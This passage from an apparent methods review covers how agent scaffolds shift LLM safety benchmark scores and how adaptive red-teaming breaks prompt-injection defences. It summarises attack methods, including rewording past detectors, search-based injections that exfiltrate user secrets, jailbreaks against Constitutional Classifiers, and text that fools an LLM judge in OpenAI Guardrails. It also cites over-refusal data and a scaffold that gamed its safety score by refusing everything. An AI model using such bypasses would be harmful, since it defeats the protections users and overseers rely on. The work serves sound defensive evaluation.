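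The study used six models as they stood in February 2026: GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Each answered the same questions in four configurations:

- A direct call, with no scaffold.
- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- A critic, in which a second call to the same model looks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, after which the model may revise its answer once.
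- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers.

The questions came from four tests. BBQ measures social bias with questions about short passages, and the right answer is "unknown" when the passage does not contain the answer. TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions. The third test, a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench, measures whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The fourth measures sycophancy. The four tests have 2,617 questions in total, so six models in four configurations gave 62,808 responses, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions.

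The table shows the share of safe answers from direct calls and how many percentage points each scaffold added or took away.

| Test | Direct call | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four pooled | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

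Under map-reduce, measured safety fell by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Gringras recalculated the effect in 18 ways, varying which tests and models to include and how to treat unreadable answers, and measured safety fell in all 18.

The table counts different kinds of answers as "safe", including true answers to trivia questions and "unknown" as an answer about a stranger. The rise of 6.7 points on XSTest and OR-Bench is also less reassuring than it looks, because models generally refused less under map-reduce. GPT-5.2's wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. The test has three times as many harmless requests as harmful ones, so a model that refuses less of everything will tend to score higher.

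### Showing that two systems are the same

ReAct and the critic each changed pooled safety by less than one point. A small test can miss a large difference, so showing that they make no practical difference requires equivalence testing. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Gringras set the margin at 2 points in either direction.

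The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against a loss of 2 points or more and one against a gain of 2 points or more. If both use a 5% significance level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. The interval was −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic, so both passed. Both intervals also exclude zero, so the two scaffolds probably do reduce pooled safety, but by less than the 2-point margin. Neither would have passed with a 1-point margin.

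Showing that two systems are equally safe takes a lot of data. If both gave safe answers 75% of the time, a builder would need about 8,000 independent answers from each to have an 80% chance of showing that their rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. Gringras had about 15,000 answers per configuration.

The pooled result can still hide large effects. The critic lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1, and these changes largely cancelled out. Without TruthfulQA, the critic's pooled effect would have been about −3 points, well outside the margin. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and test passed the equivalence test: ReAct on BBQ, TruthfulQA and sycophancy, and the critic on XSTest/OR-Bench. A builder who cited the pooled figure to show that adding a critic is harmless would be wrong about bias questions.

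The critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage gave the answer, but raised it from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage didn't. A recruiter who asked the screening system which of two applicants had managed a team might be told that it's impossible to know, even though one of the CVs gives the answer.

Averages also hide changes in individual answers. As a control, Gringras included factual questions about AI, on which scaffolds were not expected to matter. Map-reduce moved the average by only 0.8 points, but it changed nearly 31% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

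### What happened to the answer options

The fall under map-reduce might simply be due to missing answer options. BBQ and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests, and a model that splits a question into parts usually leaves out the options. Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, since some of the questions had none. They reached none of the 150 calls that answered the first part, three of the 148 that answered the second and five of the 125 that answered the third. Nearly all of these calls therefore answered open questions. The final call saw the original question with its options and had to match the partial answers to them.

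The format of a question can change safety scores even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. The open form raised the share of safe answers by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy, and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 9.2 points. The least sycophantic model also changed, from GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions (57.1% non-sycophantic, against 42.1% for Opus) to Opus on open ones (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). Judge error may explain part of each gap between formats, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones.

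To see how much of the fall came from the missing options, Gringras tested a variant of map-reduce on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. Every call in this variant included the options and an instruction to consider them.

| Model | Safe, direct call | Safe, map-reduce | Safe, options restored | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
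| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, these models lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce and regained 103 of them, about 60%, when the options were restored. Much of the drop on these two tests therefore reflects how the scaffold presented the questions and is weak evidence about the models' willingness to behave well. The percentages for individual models are rough. GPT-5.2's confidence interval, for example, runs from 4% to 67%. The variant also changed two things at once by restoring the options and adding an instruction. The cause of the remaining loss is unknown.

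A small comparison with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building scaffolds, supports the same conclusion. LangChain's version of map-reduce includes the original question in each separate call. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, accuracy fell by 4 points with LangChain's version and by 28 points with Gringras's.

Gringras also tested whether models do worse simply because a scaffold makes them reason at greater length, and found that longer reasoning alone does not produce the drop in scores. The test used a chain-of-thought control, a single call that asks the model to reason before answering and leaves the question and options intact. On 200 questions, the control changed the scores of five models by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points.

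To test whether the number of calls matters, Gringras built three chains that each made four calls and differed only in their instructions, which asked for minimal, moderate or aggressive checking. On BBQ, each model's accuracy with the minimal chain stayed within 4 points of its accuracy with a direct call. Aggressive checking for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22 points (Mistral). The models again overused "unknown", which rose from 9.4% to 31.6% of answers to questions that the passage settled. On TruthfulQA, aggressive checking for misconceptions raised accuracy in all six models, by up to 18.7 points (Llama).

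Gringras concludes that these effects come from the content of the instructions, not the length of the chain. The BBQ results support this well, but the TruthfulQA results support it less, because Llama gained 10.3 of its 18.7 points from the minimal chain. Still, the wording of a review step clearly matters a lot, and the same kind of strictness can help on one test and hurt on another. Removing a critic altogether doesn't show the effect of its wording. To measure that, researchers also need to replace the critic's instructions with neutral ones and keep the extra calls.

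### One scaffold, opposite effects

Map-reduce barely changed the average share of non-sycophantic answers, because Opus's share fell by 16.8 points (from 49.0% to 32.2%) while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points (from 11.0% to 29.8%).

Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions the models wrote. The test's prompts describe a user with stated opinions, and some sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or views. When they did, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus repeated such details in about half of its sub-question sets and Llama in about a quarter, which fits the difference between their results. But DeepSeek repeated them most often and lost only 4.2 points. Gringras did this analysis after seeing the results and presents it as an association. Llama also started so low that almost any disruption to its usual answers would probably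 have raised its score.

Whatever the cause, the average was no guide to how map-reduce would affect a particular model. The scaffold by itself explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test. Scaffolds can still matter in particular cases. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst configurations differed by 47.5 points. For the same reason, Gringras opposes reducing a model's safety to a single score. The study estimated the reliability of such a score for ranking models at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to base a decision on.

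### How firm the numbers are

Gringras reports several departures from the registered plan. Gringras added Mistral Large after registering, replaced the planned statistical model with a simpler one, and mistakenly limited all configurations to 1,024 tokens per call, although the plan allowed scaffolds 2,048. The items first registered as a sycophancy test turned out to be the factual questions about AI, so Gringras registered a proper sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the factual questions as the control. The chains with equal calls had their own pre-registration, but Gringras reused questions from the main study instead of fresh ones and skipped the planned tests, so the paper calls these results descriptive.

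An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by searching for keywords, although the plan called for a language model as judge. The paper later went back to the judge. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. The plan was worth having because, without it, the choice of scoring method would have looked like a technicality to readers.

The pooled result changed less under these corrections than the results for single models did. An earlier summary already gave the loss under map-reduce as 7.3 points. But a policy brief from February 2026 reported losses of 11.2 points for Opus and 3.3 for Llama 4, while the October version reports a loss of 15.5 for Opus and a gain of 0.9 for Llama. A builder who used the February figures to choose a model for a map-reduce system would have relied on numbers that later changed by about four points.

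Programming errors also produced convincing but misleading results. In a side experiment with commercial frameworks, the scoring program sometimes read the pronoun "I" as the answer to a multiple-choice question. Correcting this error shrank the gap between two frameworks on the factual questions from 48 points to 15. In another case, the program did not show the models the answer options, so none of them chose "unknown" on BBQ and all of them appeared heavily biased. Gringras found both errors by reading the raw questions and answers, and the statistical checks had missed the first.

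The study's most important limits are in what it covers. It measures bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal, which are relatively easy to measure, and Gringras warns that scaffolds may affect dangerous capabilities or deception quite differently. The scaffolds were simple default versions without search or long-term memory. Each had its own internal prompts, so the comparison can't separate the effect of an architecture from the effect of the wording of its prompts. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also wrote much of the testing software. When Opus's results are excluded, the loss under map-reduce falls to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small losses from ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. Gringras asks for an independent replication using software built with a different model's help.

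### Searching for safer scaffolds

If nobody can predict what a scaffold will do, one response is to generate many and keep the best. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) automates this with a search modelled on evolution, starting from seven scaffolds designed by people. These include debate and self-consistency, which takes a vote among several answers. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes new scaffolds as Python programs by altering one scaffold or combining two. The software tests each new scaffold for capability and safety and groups similar designs together. It picks a design as a possible parent for the next generation if no other design in its group beats it on one score without doing worse on the other. A run lasts 20 generations of ten scaffolds each.

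The paper reports an average relative gain in safety of 79.4% over three runs, each of which used a different capability test. The safest of the original scaffolds scored 40.8 out of 100 on the safety test. The scaffolds chosen from the three runs scored 86.0, 84.4 and 49.2, an average of 73.2, which is 32.4 points higher.

The search also produced a scaffold that got a misleadingly high safety score, 95.2, by apologising and refusing any question outside its subject. Rosser and Foerster caught this with a separate test of helpfulness, on which the scaffold scored 49.6 and the original scaffolds scored between 85 and 88. They excluded it from the average.

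Two of the three chosen scaffolds still lost some capability or helpfulness as they gained safety. The one that scored 86.0 for safety scored 62.0 on reading comprehension, lower than six of the seven originals, so the paper's claim to have maintained or improved capability does not fit it well. The one that scored 84.4 for safety matched the originals on capability but scored only 76.0 for helpfulness. The third kept both its capability and its helpfulness but gained only 8.4 points in safety.

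Rosser and Foerster also ran the search with the safety score reversed to reward harmful answers. After ten generations, the most harmful scaffold scored 81.6 for harm, compared with 76.8 for the worst of the originals, and was about as capable as the originals. Rosser and Foerster suggest that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's defences than to strengthen them. The evidence for this is weak because the two scores' confidence intervals overlap. The measurements may also be less stable than those intervals imply, since an original scaffold that assigns roles to the model scored 18.0 for safety in the first experiment but 46.4 for harm in the second, which corresponds to a safety score of 53.6.

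A search of this kind produces a finished scaffold but doesn't show what each part contributes. The scaffold may contain a critic, a vote and some leftover code that does nothing, so someone still has to test it with the parts removed in all combinations. It was also chosen for having the best score among about 200 candidates, so part of that score will be luck. Rosser and Foerster dealt with this properly by reporting results on 250 questions held back from the search.

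More recent searches try to prevent cheating as they run. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that agents evolved only for security became more secure on tasks that they then failed to complete. When the search optimized for both task completion and security, its best agent improved by 13.3 points in completion and 20 in security, though these gains were measured on the tasks used in the search. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) considers only scaffolds that remain useful, and evolves new attacks alongside them so that the scaffolds do not merely adapt to a fixed test.

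### When a result lapses

All this evidence is about specific configurations, meaning a particular model with particular prompts, tools and code. In an extreme example, *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) placed the same malicious add-on in three agent frameworks, all running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one framework the model refused every time, and in the other two the attack succeeded in 90% and 95% of runs. The study picked this combination because it showed the largest difference, so most combinations will vary less. But a developer who had tested only the first framework would not have known that the attack usually succeeded in the other two.

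The builder therefore has to rerun the tests after changing the model or a prompt. The old result is still some evidence about the new system, just as one model's results are some evidence about another's, but Gringras's sycophancy figures show how weak that evidence can be. Rerunning the tests is much easier if the builder has kept the test cases, the scoring code and an exact record of the model version, settings and prompts.

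Sometimes the configuration changes without the builder's knowledge. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examines the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies, and finds no case in which an outsider could trace a published safety evaluation to the system that users now reach. In *The Name Is Not the Model*, a safety result for one provider's model did not hold for another provider's model of the same name. The cause may have been different filters, settings or software rather than a different model. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy responses because they came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

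Ablation results go out of date in the same way. In the invented system with a rule prompt and a critic, the builder finds that removing the critic raises unsafe answers only from 8% to 10%, and drops it to save money. A year later, a colleague who has never seen the ablation deletes most of the rules from the prompt. Each change looks minor, but removing the critic had little effect only because the rules were there, and the rate of unsafe answers could now climb towards 40%.

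## Attacks designed against the particular system

A robustness claim has to cover adaptive attackers, who study a system and design their attacks for it. Fixed tests leave these attackers out. Published defences have mostly done badly against them, including many that scored almost perfectly on fixed tests.

### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the design

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Designs leak when staff change jobs, products go on sale or people copy code, and the builder may never find out. Security testers therefore usually give the attacker the design. If the attack still fails, ignorance of the design can't explain the failure, so it is evidence that the defence is strong.

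A weak defence can look strong when the attacker doesn't know how it works. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an open-source prompt-injection detector that uses a public table of synonyms to recognise reworded attacks. The detector caught 19 of 20 standard attacks. Munirathinam, who developed it, then rewrote all 20 with words that weren't in the table, and it caught none.

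Researchers working on image classifiers learned this lesson repeatedly. Around 2013 they found that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, could make a classifier mislabel it. Variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. Some defences had only confused the programs that searched for harmful changes. Those changes still existed, and attacks prepared on an undefended classifier could still work. One approach that did give protection was to generate new attacks throughout training and train the classifier to resist them, but it protected only against the kinds of attack it covered.

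### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Research on language models largely forgot this history, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences belong to four families:

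- Prompting. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an automatically optimised safety prompt.
- Training. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor classify text as safe or unsafe.
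- Secret checks. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test that the attacker supposedly does not know about. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from an injected instruction.

The study used four kinds of attacker. Each proposes an attack, scores the result and revises the best attempts. The first uses gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the model's output. The second is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks. The third is a search program that uses a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attacks, and the fourth is a human attacker.

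AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but the search program's attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. On HarmBench, reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in all cases against Circuit Breakers. They also succeeded against StruQ in every case tried, and made a model protected by Data Sentinel do the attacker's task about as accurately as an unprotected one.

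The MELON experiment also measured how much knowing the design helps an attacker. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON and in 95% with full knowledge of the paper and code.

The next table shows how the defences that Nasr and colleagues added to ordinary models performed on AgentDojo. Each attack success rate is the share of 80 test cases in which the attack succeeded, and the search could make up to 800 attempts on each case.

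| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
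| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search found an attack that worked in three quarters of cases. Someone who ran only the fixed attack could have concluded that the model needed no protection.

The 1% for prompting defences matches the result for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. But on Gemini, Spotlighting barely changed the fixed attack's success rate.

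PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues say the prompting defences made the models no more robust. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting lowered the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The search varies a lot between runs, so knowing how much of that drop is real would require repeating it.

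### People and programs

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote the text to inject and watched the agent respond. They did not know that some challenges included a defence.

In 29 scenarios, both the search program and people attacked the same system. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario, but this compares one run of the program with up to several hundred people. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The comparison is good evidence that a crowd finds attacks a program misses, but weaker evidence that a skilled person beats a program.

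The competition also shows why a report must state the unit of its attack success rate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON made each attempt much less likely to work, but some still succeeded. Three defended systems had a rate of 0.0% per submission, although the paper says competitors beat every challenge. This may be due to rounding or to the competition's stricter scoring, which required the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's.

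On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate per submission was 9.3% without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons from all this:

1. Small fixed tests can mislead. Defences that report rates near zero on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.
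2. Automated attacks are useful, but surviving them is not enough. A test can fail to break a defence, but it cannot prove that the defence is robust.
3. People still find attacks that programs miss. Companies should tell their testers how the defence works, and academics should try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try.
4. Models that judge whether an attack succeeded are unreliable, because an attack program can learn to fool the judge. In one experiment, the program raised its score just by repeating a phrase many times. The researchers therefore checked successful attacks by hand.

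The study is a limited guide to any particular product. Its rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. The attackers had large computing budgets, and their search program had access to each filter's confidence score, which a job applicant normally wouldn't have. The study shows that a skilled and persistent attacker can beat these defences, but not that an ordinary applicant could do so with one CV. It also left out CaMeL and other plan-first defences, because in most of the chosen tasks the agent's plan did not depend on untrusted data, so the attacks were bound to fail.

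### New attacks after new training

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result with two small models seven months earlier, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tried eight defences, including a model-based detector for which they cite GPT-Eliezer. Adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of cases against every defence. Protect AI's detector flagged 61 of the 100 original attacks, but only one of the adaptive attacks on one agent and ten on the other.

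The original attacks succeeded in only 9% of cases against the undefended agent built on Llama 3. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against the same agent with a defence added, so the 9% rate was weak evidence of its security. Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker complete access to the models, which suits a stress test but is more than most attackers have. They also didn't test defences in combination, and their 100 cases covered only 52 different attacker goals.

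In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether training could prevent such attacks. In their threat model, an attacker can put text into an email or calendar event and wants the agent to send out a secret, such as the user's passport number. The attacker does not know the secret or the earlier conversation, so the same injected text has to work on conversations the attacker has never seen.

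Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses, then tested it on a large set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded in 92% of cases against Gemini 2.0, but they succeeded in 18% against Gemini 2.5. When an attack program could develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, its best attacks succeeded in 94.6% of cases in the calendar scenario and 53.6% in the email scenario. Training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The training clearly helped, but testing with the old attacks greatly overstated how much.

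Tuning an attack to a defence sometimes makes it weaker. Shi and colleagues also tried three attack programs against eight added defences on Gemini 2.0. The tuned version did at least as well as the untuned one in 16 of 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight. They suspect that, as is known to happen with image classifiers, the defence disrupts the attack's search without removing the weakness. A tester should therefore also try attacks prepared on the undefended system.

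### Tests that were adaptive but weak

An attack described as adaptive may still be weak. PromptArmor is a defence that uses an ordinary language model to find and delete injected instructions before an agent reads them. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an adaptive attack on this defence succeeded in only 0.34% of cases on AgentDojo. The attack came from AgentVigil, a program that some of the same researchers had helped develop, and no human attackers took part.

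Without PromptArmor in place, the attacks that AgentVigil had developed against PromptArmor succeeded in 37% of cases, while those it had developed against the undefended agent succeeded in 70%. Either PromptArmor was hard to beat, or AgentVigil's search went wrong and produced poor attacks. Testing with a stronger attacker would help settle which. Stronger attacks did get past the Sanitizer that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested, which works in much the same way as PromptArmor.

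*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* used a more persistent attacker. An attack program tried to extract three secrets that a builder had placed in a system prompt. It made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from each response. Input screening failed in round 39, security rules in the system prompt in round 49, markers around the user's text in round 84, and an explicit ranking of instructions in round 247. Rules placed both before and after the user's text lasted longest, until round 277. After 25 rounds this last defence had leaked only fragments of the prompt, so a short test would have made it look strong.

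An output filter that blocks responses containing text from the system prompt had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks, by the paper's count. (Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.) This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring program also looked for exact matches to the system prompt, so the filter blocked almost everything the scorer could have counted as a leak. Both would have missed a secret revealed in encoded form, as the paper acknowledges. The result supports the claim that the filter stops word-for-word leaks, which its code already makes likely, but provides almost no evidence about other leaks. The study came from Swept AI, which sells security testing, and a University of Michigan researcher.

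A test can also target only one part of a system. Munirathinam wrote 20 attacks to defeat a second detector, which missed all of them. The full set of detectors blocked all 20, which is encouraging, but the attacks weren't designed to get past the other detectors. Munirathinam acknowledges this and lists a test against every layer as future work.

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how thorough a test was. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, describes an experiment in which researchers in Canada, China and Sweden ran two attack programs against the same small model. The first program found 7,132 successful attacks and the second found 4,282. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each set and tested both copies against attacks that neither had seen. Those attacks succeeded in up to 19 of 40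 tasks against the copy trained on the larger set, compared with 11 against the other.

With only 40 tasks, that difference could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of four setups. The researchers suspect that once a program finds a trick that works, it keeps reusing it with new wording. As with related cases in a fixed test, thousands of rewordings may provide little more information than a few distinct attacks. A builder should therefore report how many different techniques worked or failed, as well as the number of attacks.

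### Constitutional Classifiers: a claim tested in the open

In early 2025, Anthropic made an unusually specific claim about the robustness of its Constitutional Classifiers, then let the public attack them. The classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs, and a written "constitution" defines what they should allow and block. The claim concerned universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer every question on a forbidden list. *Constitutional Classifiers* says the company hoped the classifiers would let it release models capable enough to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

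Anthropic first paid people to attack a prototype, a practice known as red-teaming. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* reports that 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it over two months, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions. Under the grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an answer counts as a break only if it covers enough of the topics on a list of what a good answer would include, so vague or useless answers don't count.

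Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, since a method that worked on some of the questions would reveal worrying gaps too. How serious this objection is depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Somebody who needs help with every stage of building a weapon may gain little from a method that works on only a few questions. But a test that counts only universal jailbreaks cannot support a claim that the model never answers a forbidden question.

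In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight questions. The Decoder reported that one participant had passed all eight levels within six days, though not yet with a universal jailbreak, and that participants had by then collectively sent about 300,000 messages and spent 3,700 hours. According to a later summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, four of the 339 participants eventually passed every level, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

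This was consistent with the earlier result. By the arithmetic for clean trials, a true rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours is compatible with 3,000 hours without a success. The paid test had ruled out a universal jailbreak that was easy to find, at least for people like its participants, but not one that was difficult to find.

The same summary reports that the classifiers lowered the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. These figures are for a later version than the prototype in the paid test, so they can't be combined with that test's 3,000 hours as evidence about a single system.

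Human red-teamers have also attacked Anthropic's next version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that in over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. According to the paper, the security company HackerOne supported the testers, and the UK and US governments' AI institutes and the nonprofit FAR.AI attacked various versions. Outside testers make the result more credible because they have less reason to go easy on the system.

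But 1,700 hours is less than the public challenge took to produce one universal jailbreak. If attackers find one every 3,700 hours on average, the chance that they find none in 1,700 hours is

e^(−1,700/3,700) ≈ 63%

Even if the new version were no stronger than the public demonstration, it would probably still have passed. But an hour of testing by a specialist may be worth many hours by a casual participant, which would make the new result more impressive. Readers can judge this only if they know who the testers were and what the testers knew.

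### What a red-teaming report should disclose

"We attacked the system and failed to break it" can describe an afternoon's work by its builder or months of work by rivals. To tell these apart, readers need the following:

- The threat model and what counted as success. The report should give the unit too, since a defence can stop 99.6% of submissions and still fail in every scenario.
- What the attackers knew. They might have had the code, the system prompt and the filter's scores, or only the system's replies. If the builder withheld the design, the report should say so and explain why real attackers could not learn it.
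- How much effort they made, in attempts, hours, computing and money. It should also say how many distinct techniques they tried.
- Who they were. Their number, skills, pay and ties to the builder all affect how hard they tried and how likely they were to succeed.
- The stopping rule, which says when the test was to end. The report should include earlier rounds and any changes the builder made between them.

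When a team decides to stop testing affects how much weight a week without successful attacks should carry. Suppose a team attacks its system for a week, fixes whatever it finds, and repeats this until no attack succeeds for a week, then reports only that week. Even if every version has only a 10% chance of surviving a week, the team has a 65% chance of getting such a week within ten weeks (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Its report would look the same as one from a team whose system survived the first week. To avoid this, a team can set the amount of testing in advance, report every round, and give the final version to new attackers.

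A useful report on the CV-screening system might include a statement like this (the figures are invented): "Six paid testers from outside the company had the source code and 40 hours each. They could submit any CV, and an attack succeeded if it raised an applicant's score by at least ten points in half of repeated runs. They tried 14 techniques, and two succeeded. The builder fixed both. Six new testers, also with 40 hours each, then found one more." This statement includes three successful attacks, but it is much better evidence than a claim of "no successful attacks" without details.

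### Could any defence pass?

Builders might object that this standard is impossible to meet. Anthropic says it knows of no fully robust deep-learning model in production, and Nasr and colleagues accept that no experiment can prove robustness. If every system eventually fails against an attacker with enough time, a failure is weak evidence of whether the system is better than its rivals.

A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish between defences if all of them eventually fail, but testers can also measure the attempts, hours or money needed to break each one. Similarly, a bank's safe doesn't have to be impossible to open, as long as opening it takes a burglar longer than the police take to arrive.

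By this measure, many of the defences are little better than no defence. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 13 attempts to find a successful attack, compared with 14 against Spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard, leaving out the cases in which the search failed. A program can easily make 33 more attempts. Google DeepMind's Shi and colleagues estimated that a highly successful attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop. After the extra training, their best attack in the calendar scenario was slightly less successful, but it needed only 2,160 queries, compared with 4,320 on the older model. Constitutional Classifiers did much better, since hundreds of people took thousands of hours to find one universal jailbreak.

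Nasr and colleagues are wary of judging a defence by how much effort it takes to break. Breaking a good cipher takes more computation than anyone has, and they do not consider a defence secure in that sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. The measured effort is also only an upper limit on the effort needed, because a better attacker might find an easier way. It also applies only to the first attacker, because once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the builder blocks it.

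The same problem affects threat models that limit the attacker to a few attempts. A job applicant may get only one chance to submit a CV to a company. But if the screening system is a commercial product, the applicant might buy access to it, test as many versions as they like, and submit only one that works. The builder should then include those tests when estimating how many attempts the system must withstand.

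## Guardrail products and agent frameworks that were later bypassed

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested included commercial products, but most attacks on products become public one at a time, when a security researcher publishes a bypass. Like a medical case report of one patient's reaction to a drug, a published bypass can establish that an attack works, and sometimes why, but not how often.

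A reader also needs to know which part of the product failed. Sometimes a model-based check classifies an attack as harmless, and sometimes a bug in ordinary software lets the attacker avoid the check. Jailbreak tests can find the first kind of weakness, but finding the second requires the methods engineers use to find bugs in any other program.

### A judge with the same weakness as its model

On 6 October 2025, OpenAI released Guardrails, a set of checks that developers can place around a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Most of the checks, including those for jailbreaks and prompt injection, use a language model as the judge, much as GPT-Eliezer did. Four days later, *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025) described successful bypasses of both the jailbreak and prompt injection checks. McCauley and Schulz work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security.

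The judge in the jailbreak check gives each prompt a confidence score for being a jailbreak, and the software blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. McCauley and Schulz used OpenAI's recommended settings, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a threshold of 0.7. They first sent a known jailbreak asking for dangerous biological instructions. The judge scored it 0.95, and the software blocked it. When they added text aimed at the judge, the score fell to 0.675 and the protected model answered the request.

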